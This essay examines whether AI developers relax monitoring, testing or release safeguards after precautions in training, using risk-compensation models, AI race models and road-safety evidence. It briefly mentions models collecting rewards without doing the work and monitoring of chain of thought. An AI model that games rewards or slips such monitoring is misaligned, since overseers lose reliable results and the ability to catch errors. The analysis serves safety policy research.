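# Whether precautionary training choices lead AI developers to relax later safeguards

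## Training stages, later safeguards and how one could affect the other

Large language models power chatbots and coding agents. They can do harm when a user extracts dangerous knowledge from them, or when a model acting on its own does something its developer did not intend. Developers try to reduce these risks at many points, from the choice of training data to the months after release. A *precautionary training choice* is a decision during training that gives up some speed, capability or money to lower risk. A *later safeguard* is a limit or check that the developer applies after that choice, such as monitoring, testing before release, a slower release, or a cap on further training.

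Safety plans usually rely on both precautions in training and later safeguards. Every individual safeguard has known weaknesses, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the second *International AI Safety Report* that preventing some harms may take several layers. But precautions in training may change what people decide about later safeguards. The economist Sam Peltzman made a similar argument about road safety in 1975, claiming that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. Whether AI developers do anything similar is an open question, and nobody has measured it inside a lab.

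Suppose a lab has removed papers on dangerous virology from the text used in the first stage of training a new model. That stage is over, and the lab must now decide how much computing power and how many practice episodes to use for reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage that rewards the model for successful behaviour. It must also decide how much of the model's activity to monitor and when to release it. Before anyone proposed filtering the text, the lab planned four weeks of RL, monitoring of every conversation and six weeks of testing. It could keep that plan. It could also run RL for six weeks, monitor one conversation in ten and test for three weeks, but the product might then be no safer than if the lab had skipped the filtering and followed its original plan.

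### From raw text to a released model

Developers start by collecting text from across the internet, deleting duplicates and filtering out material they do not want the model to learn. This is the earliest stage at which they can take a precaution, and according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most frontier labs already do some basic filtering for safety. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a two-step filter for text related to biological weapons. A keyword search passed about 92 percent of documents, and a small classifier judged the rest. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the model.

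The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and acquires most of its general knowledge. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company, which publishes its models for anyone to download, filtered its data for pornography, personal details and other harmful content. It then trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 22 days, using 6,144 graphics processors. Developers can also take a precaution at this stage by adding text about well-behaved AI systems, which is called alignment pretraining. Reflection AI followed pretraining with a shorter "midtraining" stage on more specialised material. Any filter has to cover that material as well, or the model could still learn from the dangerous text the filter was meant to remove.

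Post-training turns the text predictor into a usable assistant or agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts it towards whatever earned a reward. Beam's main RL run lasted four weeks on about 10,500 processors and produced more than 100 million attempts. Measured in processor-days, it was roughly twice the size of Beam's pretraining. By contrast, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts RL at 3.75 percent of pretraining compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025. Beam's scores were still rising with added RL, so there was no natural stopping point and someone had to choose when to stop.

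From reinforcement learning (RL) onwards, a developer can tighten or loosen most controls. For example, it can pause or cap the run as a precaution, or extend it. Reflection AI confined Beam's practice tasks to sandboxes, isolated computing environments with rules about which internet addresses the model could reach, because a model with open access could damage outside systems or collect rewards without doing the work. On some tasks, a separate judge model could also veto a reward after the automatic checks had passed. Such controls cost money and slow training, which gives a hurried or confident team a reason to reduce them.

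The last stages are testing, release and monitoring, though developers usually alternate between training and testing several times before release. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can filter inputs and outputs, watch for malicious users, and read the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. The company can also reduce any of these safeguards later. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that define it, removes most of these options because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. For an open model, the tests before release are therefore close to the last safeguard the developer controls.

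### Five ways a precaution could change later decisions

Risk compensation occurs when people take more risks because they believe the danger has fallen. In a lecture to injury-prevention specialists, James Hedlund described it as the theory that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. Lab managers who trust the filter, for example, might let the model practise with open internet access during RL. The effect depends on how well people believe the filter works, so a filter that everyone thinks useless would produce no risk compensation, while one that everyone overrates could produce a great deal.

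In time recovery, people try to regain elsewhere the time or output lost to a precaution, which they can do without any change of belief. For example, a lab that lost three weeks to filtering might cut three weeks from its release tests to keep the launch date. Broken hardware would create the same pressure, and it is common. Beam's pretraining run needed 103 recoveries from interruptions. The pressure should depend on how much time or output the precaution took. The filtering run by O'Brien and colleagues took about a day and a half on 80 processors, which leaves little to regain, whereas a pause in RL can idle thousands of processors for weeks.

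Deleting whole documents as a precaution can also reduce capability, because it removes harmless text along with the dangerous passages. The lab might then add RL to make up the loss, but that does not always work. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divided a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and RL, and found that a larger share for RL helped only once pretraining had produced a strong enough starting model. For larger models, extra RL barely changed how often at least one of sixteen attempts succeeded.

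Substitution between safeguards means removing one safeguard because people think another provides the same protection. For example, a lab might switch off its monitor for biology questions because the model was not trained on the dangerous papers. The team believes the monitor is redundant, so it can make this choice without being willing to accept more risk. Whether the team is right depends on how much the two safeguards overlap.

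Moral licensing is feeling freer to act badly after acting well. Executives who have publicly announced the filter might feel they have done their part and approve a release despite a known gap in monitoring. Because the motive is a sense of credit, the neglected safeguard could concern a hazard unrelated to virology.

An early precaution can also make developers more cautious later. Engineers who build a filter may discover how much dangerous text slipped past it and ask for longer testing. Seat belt laws may have had a similar effect. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), Evans judged, on weak evidence, that drivers required by law to wear seat belts were more likely to become careful than careless, perhaps because fastening the belt reminded them that they could crash.

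### The offset fraction

Offsetting is any later change in behaviour that cancels part or all of a precaution's benefit, whatever its motive. The offset fraction gives its size:

offset fraction = 1 − (actual risk reduction ÷ reduction expected if behaviour had not changed)

Take expected harm, which weighs each bad outcome by its probability. The lab puts it at 10 units without the filter and at 6 with the filter, if the rest of the plan stays as it was. Then the lab lengthens RL and thins its monitoring, and expected harm ends at 8. The filter should have removed 4 units and in practice removed 2, so the offset fraction is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. Half the benefit has gone. Other outcomes from the same starting point look like this:

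| Expected harm after the lab's later decisions | Actual reduction | Offset fraction | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −0.25 | Later caution has added to the benefit |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | No offsetting |
| 8 | 2 | 0.5 | Half the benefit has gone |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | The whole benefit has gone |
| 11 | −1 | 1.25 | The precaution has backfired |

The arithmetic comes from traffic research. Evans wrote the actual change in safety as (1 + *f*) times the change that engineers expected, where *f* represents the response of road users. The offset fraction is −*f*. Evans avoided calling this quantity "risk compensation" because the term implies a cause that cannot be determined from accident figures. An offset fraction of 0.5 at an AI lab could likewise result from overconfidence, a missed deadline, or both.

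A philosophical argument in *AI Safety* (2024) shows how values above 1 could arise. Chalk improves a climber's grip, so she gets higher before she falls, and the fall does more damage. Similarly, if a safety measure postpones an AI system's first failure until the system is more powerful, and failures of more powerful systems are worse, the measure raises expected harm. The conclusion follows from those premises, but the argument also assumes that a failure eventually happens. If chalk gets the climber safely to the top, it only helps her. It is also disputed whether precautions lead developers to build more powerful systems than they otherwise would.

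The expected reduction in the formula is harder to estimate than the example suggests. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites two studies in which removing undesired content from pretraining made it harder to train correct refusals on the same subject. Such a filter weakens a later safeguard. Because this loss comes from the training method and not from a decision by the lab's managers, it belongs in the estimate of what the filter would achieve with the lab's behaviour held constant. It should not be counted as offsetting.

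### When relaxing a safeguard is justified

In the example, a lab that relaxes its safeguards and ends at 8 units of risk still carries less than the 10 it would have carried without the filter. Relaxation is justified when, as here, total risk still falls. At 10 or above, the relaxation has cancelled the gain. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) makes the same point about drivers, who can use part of a safety improvement to drive faster and remain safer than before. Some offsetting may even be good policy, since safeguards have drawbacks. Beam, for example, complied with only 81.5 percent of harmless requests in its developer's tests. A developer with good reason to think that a model lacks dangerous biological knowledge could let it answer more ordinary biology questions with little loss of safety.

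It is hard to know which hazards a precaution covers. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text, far more than models with earlier protections could. Yet the same models could use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. Filtering also appears to do less to prevent harmful tendencies, such as a readiness to produce toxic text, than to limit harmful knowledge. It might therefore justify lighter checks on what a model has memorised, but it does not justify switching off the monitor on an agent that can search the web, let alone relaxing checks on whether an agent obeys its instructions. The total risk has to include every hazard that the relaxed safeguard used to catch.

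### Other reasons a lab might relax

Suppose the lab filters its data and then halves its testing time. This sequence does not show that the filter caused the cut, because the lab might have made it anyway. Competition could have caused it. In the simulated race of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those ahead. A company paying for thousands of processors also has reason to want revenue early. Or new tests may show that the model is less capable at dangerous biology than people feared, in which case a sensible team would drop some checks with or without a filter.

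An organisation's safety standards can also slip gradually. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) compare AI labs with the organisations behind the *Challenger* launch, the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They argue that people under pressure to deliver come to treat each uneventful outcome as proof of safety, and that weak outside oversight lets standards slip. This could happen at a lab that had never taken a precaution. Their argument about AI rests on analogy, and they chose the three disasters for the quality of the records, so it explains how standards slip but not how often.

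Expecting weaker safeguards later can also lead a developer to take precautions in training. For example, a developer that intends to publish its model's weights knows it will not be able to monitor most users, and may filter the training data for that reason. An outsider would see a precaution followed by weaker monitoring, although the plan for weaker monitoring came first. Caution can also lead a company to both filter and monitor heavily, which would hide any reduction in monitoring that the filtering caused.

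To tell these possibilities apart, we need some idea of what the lab would have done without the precaution. A dated plan from before the decision would help, as would a comparison with a similar lab that faced the same rivals but did not take the precaution, though outsiders seldom get either. Bengio and colleagues report that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems. In the public statements about data filtering that O'Brien and colleagues surveyed in 2025, no developer said precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had judged the result.

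There is little direct evidence from labs beyond a few public decisions, usually accompanied by the developer's own account of its reasons. The remaining evidence comes from other settings, which vary widely in how much they resemble a lab. A driver is a distant comparison, since drivers decide alone, within seconds, and bear much of the harm from a mistake. A bank under new capital rules or a company testing self-driving cars is more like a lab because it has rivals, deadlines and safety staff, and because much of the risk falls on outsiders.

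## A model of a developer who responds to safer technology

In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell published a small mathematical model of an AI lab that decides how far to push a technology after other people have made it safer. The lab has no rivals, no deadlines and no sense of moral credit, so risk compensation is its only reason to relax. Even though it understands the risks perfectly, its best choice given its goals can be to push the technology far enough to cancel the whole benefit of a safety improvement, and sometimes far enough to leave the risk higher than before.

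### The lab's choice

The lab starts with a given amount of safety work, S. In the virology example, S includes the filtering the lab has already finished. The lab then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is, how widely people can use it, or both. A longer RL run or a broader release raises C.

If the lab had to settle C before anyone did the safety work, it could not adjust C in response, and all safety work would lower the risk. With a precaution early in training, the lab has ample opportunity to respond, because it makes its decisions about RL and release later.

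Once in use, the system either causes an existential catastrophe or turns out to be safe. The probability of survival is

P = e^(−C/S)

where e is the constant 2.718. At C = 0 survival is certain. More capability lowers P, and more safety work raises it. If humanity survives, the lab's utility, a number for how good it considers the outcome, is C + k. Catastrophe counts as zero. The constant k is therefore the value of surviving without the risky technology, and it is positive if the people at the lab think life without it is better than catastrophe. The lab maximises

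expected utility = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Each small increase in C raises the second factor at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the first at a rate of 1/S. The lab keeps going until the two rates are equal, which happens when C + k = S. Its best choice is therefore

C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, the loss exceeds the gain from the start, so the lab chooses C = 0. The results for k = 1 are as follows.

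| Safety work S | Capability C the lab chooses | Probability of survival | Probability of survival had C been 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

Doubling S from 2 to 4 would have cut the probability of catastrophe from 39 percent to 22 percent if the lab had kept C at 1. But the lab raises C from 1 to 3, and the probability rises to 53 percent. The expected reduction was 17 percentage points and the actual reduction was minus 13, so the offset fraction is about 1.8. The lab is still better off by its own measure, because its expected utility is 1.89 with C at 3 and would have been about 1.56 with C at 1.

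The result depends on k. When S doubles, the lab wants to double C + k. With k = 1, the sum goes from 2 to 4 and C goes from 1 to 3, so capability grows faster than safety work and survival becomes less likely. With k = 0, the lab doubles C, and the probability of survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work anyone does, so the offset fraction is 1. Some of the benefit remains only if k is negative, which means the people at the lab would rather face catastrophe than live without the technology.

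### Safety work as a price cut

In this model, survival depends only on the ratio of capability (C) to safety (S), so when S doubles, the lab can have twice the capability at the same risk. Trammell argues that safety work of this kind therefore acts as a subsidy on capability, although its purpose was to make survival more likely. The lab responds by choosing more capability, and its chance of survival may or may not rise.

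Some precautions instead give a lab less reason to move to a far more powerful system, because they make the system it already planned to release much safer but would do little for the more powerful one. Trammell advises preferring such measures, other things being equal. The data filter that O'Brien and colleagues built may be an example, since it gives a lab little extra freedom to release an agent that can search the web.

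### A limit on capability

So far the model has put no limit on C. In practice, more capability eventually costs more than it earns, or nobody yet knows how to build it. Suppose the lab cannot usefully go beyond C = 3. The results are the same as before up to S = 4. Beyond that point the lab has no more capability to add, so further safety work lowers the risk. At S = 8, survival recovers to about 0.69, compared with 0.42 without the cap.

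Survival is 0.61 at S = 2, then falls, and does not return to that level until S = 6. From S = 2 to S = 8, the offset fraction is about 0.7, so the precaution helps, but much less than it would have if the lab had not changed its behavior.

Aviation may have followed this path. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total. Safer aircraft made mass air travel possible, which increased the number of crashes. Later improvements greatly reduced the risk of each flight, since airlines had little to gain from responding to them by flying more recklessly.

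### What the lab believes

Trammell also considers labs that misjudge the danger. One such lab always thinks it has done twice as much safety work as it has, so it chooses C = 2S − k and runs a much higher risk at every level of S. With a positive k and no cap, extra safety work still makes survival less likely, as it did for the well-informed lab.

Mistakes about the latest improvement matter more. Suppose again that a precaution really raises S from 2 to 4, with k = 1. If the lab believes S has reached 8, it will choose C = 7, and survival falls to 0.17. If it believes S has reached only 3, it will choose C = 2, and survival stays at 0.61. If it does not notice the improvement, it leaves C at 1, and survival rises to 0.78. A team that reports how much dangerous text slipped past its filter could therefore reduce risk by correcting its managers' expectations.

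### Whether labs are holding back

The algebra proves that a rational, well-informed lab can offset a precaution completely, but it does not establish how much any actual lab offsets. Nobody has measured S, k or the cap, and Trammell chose the survival curve largely because it is easy to work with.

He would typically expect more than full offsetting if two conditions hold. Life without the technology must be better than catastrophe, and safety concerns must be keeping the lab far below the capability it would otherwise choose. He suspects the second condition explains why studies of NASCAR racing find more risk compensation than studies of ordinary driving. He guesses that offsetting is usually partial, because the conditions often fail and people take time to respond.

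One early reader objected that the second condition does not describe AI. If developers are already moving about as fast as they can, like a lab that has reached C = 3 in the capped example, they have little restraint to give up, and safety work is straightforwardly good. The reader added that much technical safety research helps developers agree on how large the risks are, which makes the most optimistic developer less likely to press ahead alone.

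Trammell largely accepted this as a description of AI in 2024. But he replied that it could well change once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks, because developers would then have a strong reason to hold back and a lot to gain from any measure that let them stop holding back. The objection therefore limits when the model applies but does not show an error in it.

AI developers showed signs of restraint in 2026. OpenAI paused parts of its training twice. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower capability development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

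These events suggest that safety concerns now sometimes affect how fast labs go. They are weak evidence that labs are far below the capability they would otherwise choose, because a run that stops briefly and then resumes still reaches nearly the capability it was heading for. The leaders' support for slowing down was also conditional. In January, Hassabis and Amodei both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei doubted anyone could enforce such a deal (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). On 29 September, six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. The accord does not address how fast they may develop (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*). Trammell's second condition looks closer to being met than it did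 in 2024, but probably does not hold yet.

### What rivals change

A lab with rivals has another reason to use up a safety gain, because a competitor may use its own gain to get ahead. The group Modeling Cooperation built an interactive version of a 2022 model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. The group gives the example of a breakthrough that makes AI systems easier to align with human values. Every company adopts it, then builds a riskier and more powerful system to beat the others, and this competition can wipe out the whole benefit. Safety improves only once more performance becomes prohibitively expensive, which plays the same role as the cap on C.

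The group thinks a breakthrough is highly unlikely to leave the world worse off. In their model, this happens only with a particular formula for deciding who wins and an improvement that works at every level of performance. Trammell's survival curve also assumes the improvement works at every level, so his offset fraction of 1.8 deserves the same caution. Complete or nearly complete offsetting requires less restrictive assumptions.

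A small safety gain can also have a large effect if it leads rivals to use a technology they had been avoiding. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. Each can wait, deploy a weaker version it understands well, or deploy the strongest version it can build. In one example, one state leads and losing the race is 30 percent as bad as a disaster. If the strongest version carries a disaster risk above about 20 percent, both states can wait for the time being. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind can still wait. Below 17 percent, both deploy the strongest version at every stage. Safety research that lowered the risk from 18 to 16 percent would therefore raise the overall probability of disaster.

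This reversal is less likely when rivals are more hostile. Stafford and colleagues explain that bitter rivals may already be deploying their strongest versions, so making those versions safer reduces the risk. This agrees with the objection to Trammell's model, since reckless competitors have no caution left to give up. Greater hostility still increases the total danger.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the effect depends on the kind of safety progress. Two firms choose their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability moves ahead of that research. Firms that pace themselves advance exactly as fast as safety research does, so faster research lets them build more without adding risk. It also makes the pacing easier to sustain. A precaution that makes it less dangerous to run ahead of safety research makes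 pacing harder to sustain. Racing is not a stable outcome when that danger is high, but the firms cannot keep up permanent pacing when it is low enough, so the precaution could turn a safe arrangement into a race.

All of these models assume that competitors respond to the level of danger. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* mostly responded to their position in the race instead, which would limit risk compensation.

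Savings can also increase risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that divide their computing power between performance and safety. When computing power gets cheaper, labs buy more of it for both. If safety and performance respond equally well to extra computing power, and a 1 percent gain in performance undoes more than 1 percent of safety, cheaper computing power makes disaster more likely. A small discount for one lab can have the same effect, but a very large discount puts that lab so far ahead that it can afford to spend heavily on safety.

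### The dangerous valley

A lab can also take on too much risk because outsiders bear most of the harm. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call this the dangerous valley problem in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. If a system is very unsafe, even a selfish developer will not deploy it, because an accident would hurt the developer too. If it is very safe, deployment is good for nearly everyone. Between these extremes, deployment can be worth the risk for the developer but not for society. A precaution that moves a very unsafe system into this middle range does harm.

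Trammell's numbers can illustrate how wide the valley might be. Keep k = 1 for the lab and the cap of C = 3, but suppose that society values life without the technology at 10. The lab starts to deploy as soon as S passes 1, but society does not benefit until S reaches about 11.4. Between those values of S, people outside the lab would be better off if the technology had stayed too dangerous to use. The value of 10 is invented, but any value well above the lab's produces a valley.

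Guest and colleagues note that the same problem can arise when a developer decides whether to start or continue a training run, since a sufficiently capable model may be dangerous before release. They distinguish it from a false sense of security, in which decision-makers think a system is safer than it is. Better testing can correct that belief but does not remove the valley, because a developer there may knowingly accept a risk to other people. They suggest licences that would let a regulator block a deployment, and better protection of model weights so that fewer people can decide alone to deploy a model. They still expect alignment work to be very beneficial overall if institutions manage these problems.

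### Relying on someone else's safeguard

The models so far leave out substitution between safeguards. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this substitution can happen between a company that builds a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a particular use. Both earn more when the final product is safer, and both pay for the safety they add.

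In a simple case of their model, each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the final product and pays half the square of the amount it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, the product has 2 units of safety, and the first company makes a profit of 1.5. If a regulator requires the second company to deliver a product with at least 1.8 units, the first company can add nothing, knowing that the second must make up the difference. The first company's profit then rises to 1.8, and the product has 1.8 units of safety, less than without the rule.

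Here the expectation of a later safeguard weakens an earlier one, the reverse of a lab that filters its data and then cuts its monitoring. The incentive is similar in both cases because one party saves money by leaving the work to another. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable minimum standards for both companies can prevent the loss. A lab could do the equivalent by setting separate requirements for monitoring and testing, so that passing one stage does not loosen the requirements for the next.

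### An estimate of the size

Gan's model, published in November 2026, gives figures for partial offsetting. In it, three labs race through a period in which AI progresses from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make models more capable. In the baseline, they use 50 percent for this, the period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

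If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive and the labs keep to the same speed, the probability falls to 63 percent. But the labs respond by raising their spending on capability research to 61 percent, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. Across several larger improvements in productivity, the labs' response offsets between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit, an offset fraction of roughly 0.3. This is much lower than in Trammell's uncapped example, probably partly because Gan's labs all stop at the same level of capability and choose only how fast to get there.

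Requiring more safety research has a similar effect. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to it from 5 to 25 percent, the labs increase capability research to 75 percent, which is all the computing power they have left. The probability of catastrophe falls to 54 percent, but it would fall to about 4 percent if the labs also followed a common rule on speed.

These figures come from a scenario, not from observed behaviour. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs would spend 50 percent on capability research. The labs in the model also choose one level of spending for the whole period, whereas a real developer can change its RL budget or release date as soon as it learns that a precaution has worked.

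## Evidence from drivers, cyclists and patients

For about fifty years, economists and psychologists have measured what people do after someone makes an activity safer. Most studied roads, where governments keep good records of deaths. Their estimates of how much of the safety benefit people offset range from none to all of it. Much of the disagreement is about the expected reduction, the part of the offset fraction that nobody can observe.

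### Peltzman's projection

According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the US government required carmakers in the mid to late 1960s to install seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without these devices. In *The effects of automobile safety regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman argued that the studies had left out how drivers would respond to the devices, and that this response had cancelled nearly all of the benefit.

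To estimate how many people would have died without the rules, he fitted an equation to the years before them, relating the death rate to income, alcohol consumption, the number of young drivers and other factors, and extended it to the years after. Total deaths were close to the projection, so the offset fraction was about 1. Fewer people died inside cars than he had projected, but more pedestrians died and non-fatal accidents increased. He expected this of sensible drivers, who have less reason to go slowly once a crash is less likely to hurt them. Peltzman said the result he was most confident in was that the rules had no effect on the death rate (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

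The rules' estimated benefit depends on how many deaths the equation projects would have occurred without them. In a year with 50,000 deaths, the rules would seem to have achieved nothing if the equation projected 50,000, but all that the engineers promised if it projected 60,000. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) reports that the US death rate fell by an average of 3 percent a year between 1920 and 2010. If the rate would have stayed flat for six years without the rules, an equation that assumed a 3 percent annual fall would project 50,000 deaths instead of the correct 60,000 and hide the whole benefit.

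*Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed the equations behind Peltzman's projection and found them too unstable for prediction. Some of his variables were arbitrary, some overlapped, and he had left out important factors. His comparison across places also disagreed with his comparison over time. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to how he grouped deaths. For example, more motorcycles on the road could raise deaths outside cars even if car drivers behaved as before. After Robertson accounted for motorcycles and removed measures he considered distorting, the same kind of model showed that regulation had reduced deaths without changing pedestrian deaths.

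Some of the evidence on the other side also depended on assuming the answer. GAO, the federal government's auditor, used crash records from North Carolina to estimate that the standards had saved about 28,230 vehicle occupants by 1974. But it assumed that cars of every model year had accidents in proportion to their numbers on the road. If drivers of the newer, safer cars were crashing more often, as Peltzman believed, that assumption would have excluded the effect from the estimate.

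Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, used data over time, as Peltzman had, and came out between the two camps. They found some offsetting, but the devices' engineering effect appeared to be much larger. Peltzman (1975) himself sounded less categorical in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a monograph published at the end of that year, where he concluded that the evidence was broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking". Decades later, in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called his original study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still held that regulation provokes some offsetting, and that the dispute was about how much.

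### Seat belt laws

American states made seat belts compulsory at different times, which gave later researchers a better basis for comparison than a projection. New York was the first, in December 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had a law. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), Cohen and Einav used annual figures for all fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, and counted deaths inside cars separately from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Seat belts don't protect people outside the car, so if belts make drivers careless, deaths in the second group should rise.

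A simple comparison of belt use with deaths is misleading because people buckle up more where driving is dangerous. To address this, Cohen and Einav first removed the effects of factors common to all states in a given year, such as safer new cars, then those of permanent differences between states, such as weather. Finally, they used only the part of belt use that they could predict from belt laws. The timing of a law depended largely on the legislative calendar, and they found no sign that states passed laws in response to an earlier trend in deaths. The table shows the estimated change in the death rate when belt use rises by 10 percent.

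| Comparison | Deaths inside cars | Deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Between states as well as over time | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Within each state over time | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| Using only changes in belt use predicted from the laws | −1.3% | −0.4% |

The first row looks like a Peltzman effect, and some earlier researchers took similar results as evidence of one. But it also implies that seat belts kill their wearers, which is a good reason to distrust it. In the last row, the figure for deaths outside cars is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

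The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that allows an increase of up to about 2 percent in deaths outside cars. With roughly 5,000 deaths outside cars each year and 35,000 inside, that would be about 100 extra deaths against some 465 lives saved. Harm to other road users could therefore have offset about a fifth of the lives saved, far less than the complete offset Peltzman reported. One version of the analysis also showed an unexplained increase of about 8 percent in deaths outside cars after states adopted "primary" laws, which let police stop a driver solely for not wearing a seat belt. The increase disappeared in another version, and Cohen and Einav doubted that careless driving had caused it.

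Two decades later, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the main results and added data up to 2019, by which time 21 more states had moved to primary enforcement. Primary laws reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 percent. The puzzling increase in deaths outside cars was no longer statistically significant in the longer data. A few other versions of the analysis, mostly those that gave populous states more weight, still showed an increase, so a small offset remains possible.

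The fall in deaths inside cars could also hide some offsetting, since a careless driver endangers passengers. Before the laws, about 30 percent of people in front seats wore belts on average, and a primary law added about 22 percentage points. If a belt reduces the wearer's risk of death by 45 percent and nothing else changes, deaths inside cars should fall by about 11 percent. They actually fell by 5 to 9 percent, for which the formula would give an offset fraction between about 0.2 and 0.55.

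Drivers who ignore seat belt laws tend to be the reckless ones who crash most. A law that mainly reaches careful people will save fewer lives than the rise in belt use suggests, even if nobody drives any differently. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans allowed for this and estimated a range for road users' responses that corresponds to an offset fraction between −0.2 and 0.1. The same problem would arise if an AI lab's data filter removed the documents that were easy to catch but missed the most dangerous ones. The filter would reduce risk less than expected, which would look like offsetting but would come from overestimating the filter.

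Maheshri and Winston contrast crash tests and police reports, which put the effect of seat belts at 40 to 60 percent, with state-level studies, which put it near 10 percent. They blame the gap on researchers who ignore selection and offsetting. But most of the gap exists because the first group measures the effect on a wearer and the second measures the effect on a population. If a belt protects its wearer by 45 percent, the expected effect of a belt law is about 11 percent. Their criticism of crash records is stronger, because a police report exists only if a crash occurred. The records therefore omit belted drivers who avoided a crash and unbelted drivers who stayed at home in the snow.

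### Anti-lock brakes

Seat belts do nothing until a car crashes, whereas anti-lock brakes change how the car handles. They keep the wheels turning under hard braking, so the driver can still steer and can usually stop sooner. One analyst predicted from past crashes that fitting anti-lock brakes to every car in Germany would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent.

Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, tested this on taxi drivers in Munich. The drivers were randomly assigned taxis with or without anti-lock brakes, so riskier drivers could not seek out the new system. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

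Some kinds of crash became less common and others more common, but the total did not change. By that measure the offset fraction was about 1. Evans concluded that the system had probably still reduced harm, though by less than engineers expected, because the new crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes had prevented. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which drivers had compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do in certain conditions. The psychologist Gerald Wilde later reported in his book *Target Risk* that drivers of the equipped taxis cornered more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately, according to observers who rode along without knowing which brakes each taxi had.

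This is among the best evidence of risk compensation outside a laboratory, because it combines random assignment with direct observation. It covers only professional drivers in one city, who were using a technology then new to them. The researchers also observed driving habits some years after counting the crashes, so they could not link a particular habit to a particular crash.

Results from taxis in Oslo partly agree. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) tested the hypothesis that drivers adapt more to equipment that prevents accidents than to equipment that only reduces injuries. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front more closely, while the researchers found no comparable response to airbags. But the drivers had not received their brakes at random, so drivers who already followed closely may have been more likely to have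 them.

American researchers found no such change. In a field study by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, drivers with anti-lock brakes did not drive faster, accelerate harder or press the brake pedal harder than other drivers. A separate NHTSA study of vehicle speeds also found no adaptation, and the researchers thought behaviour could not explain an apparent rise in single-vehicle crashes among cars with the system. Science Serving Society, Evans's website, links the brakes to a large increase in rollovers and attributes their disappointing safety record to how drivers use the extra capability.

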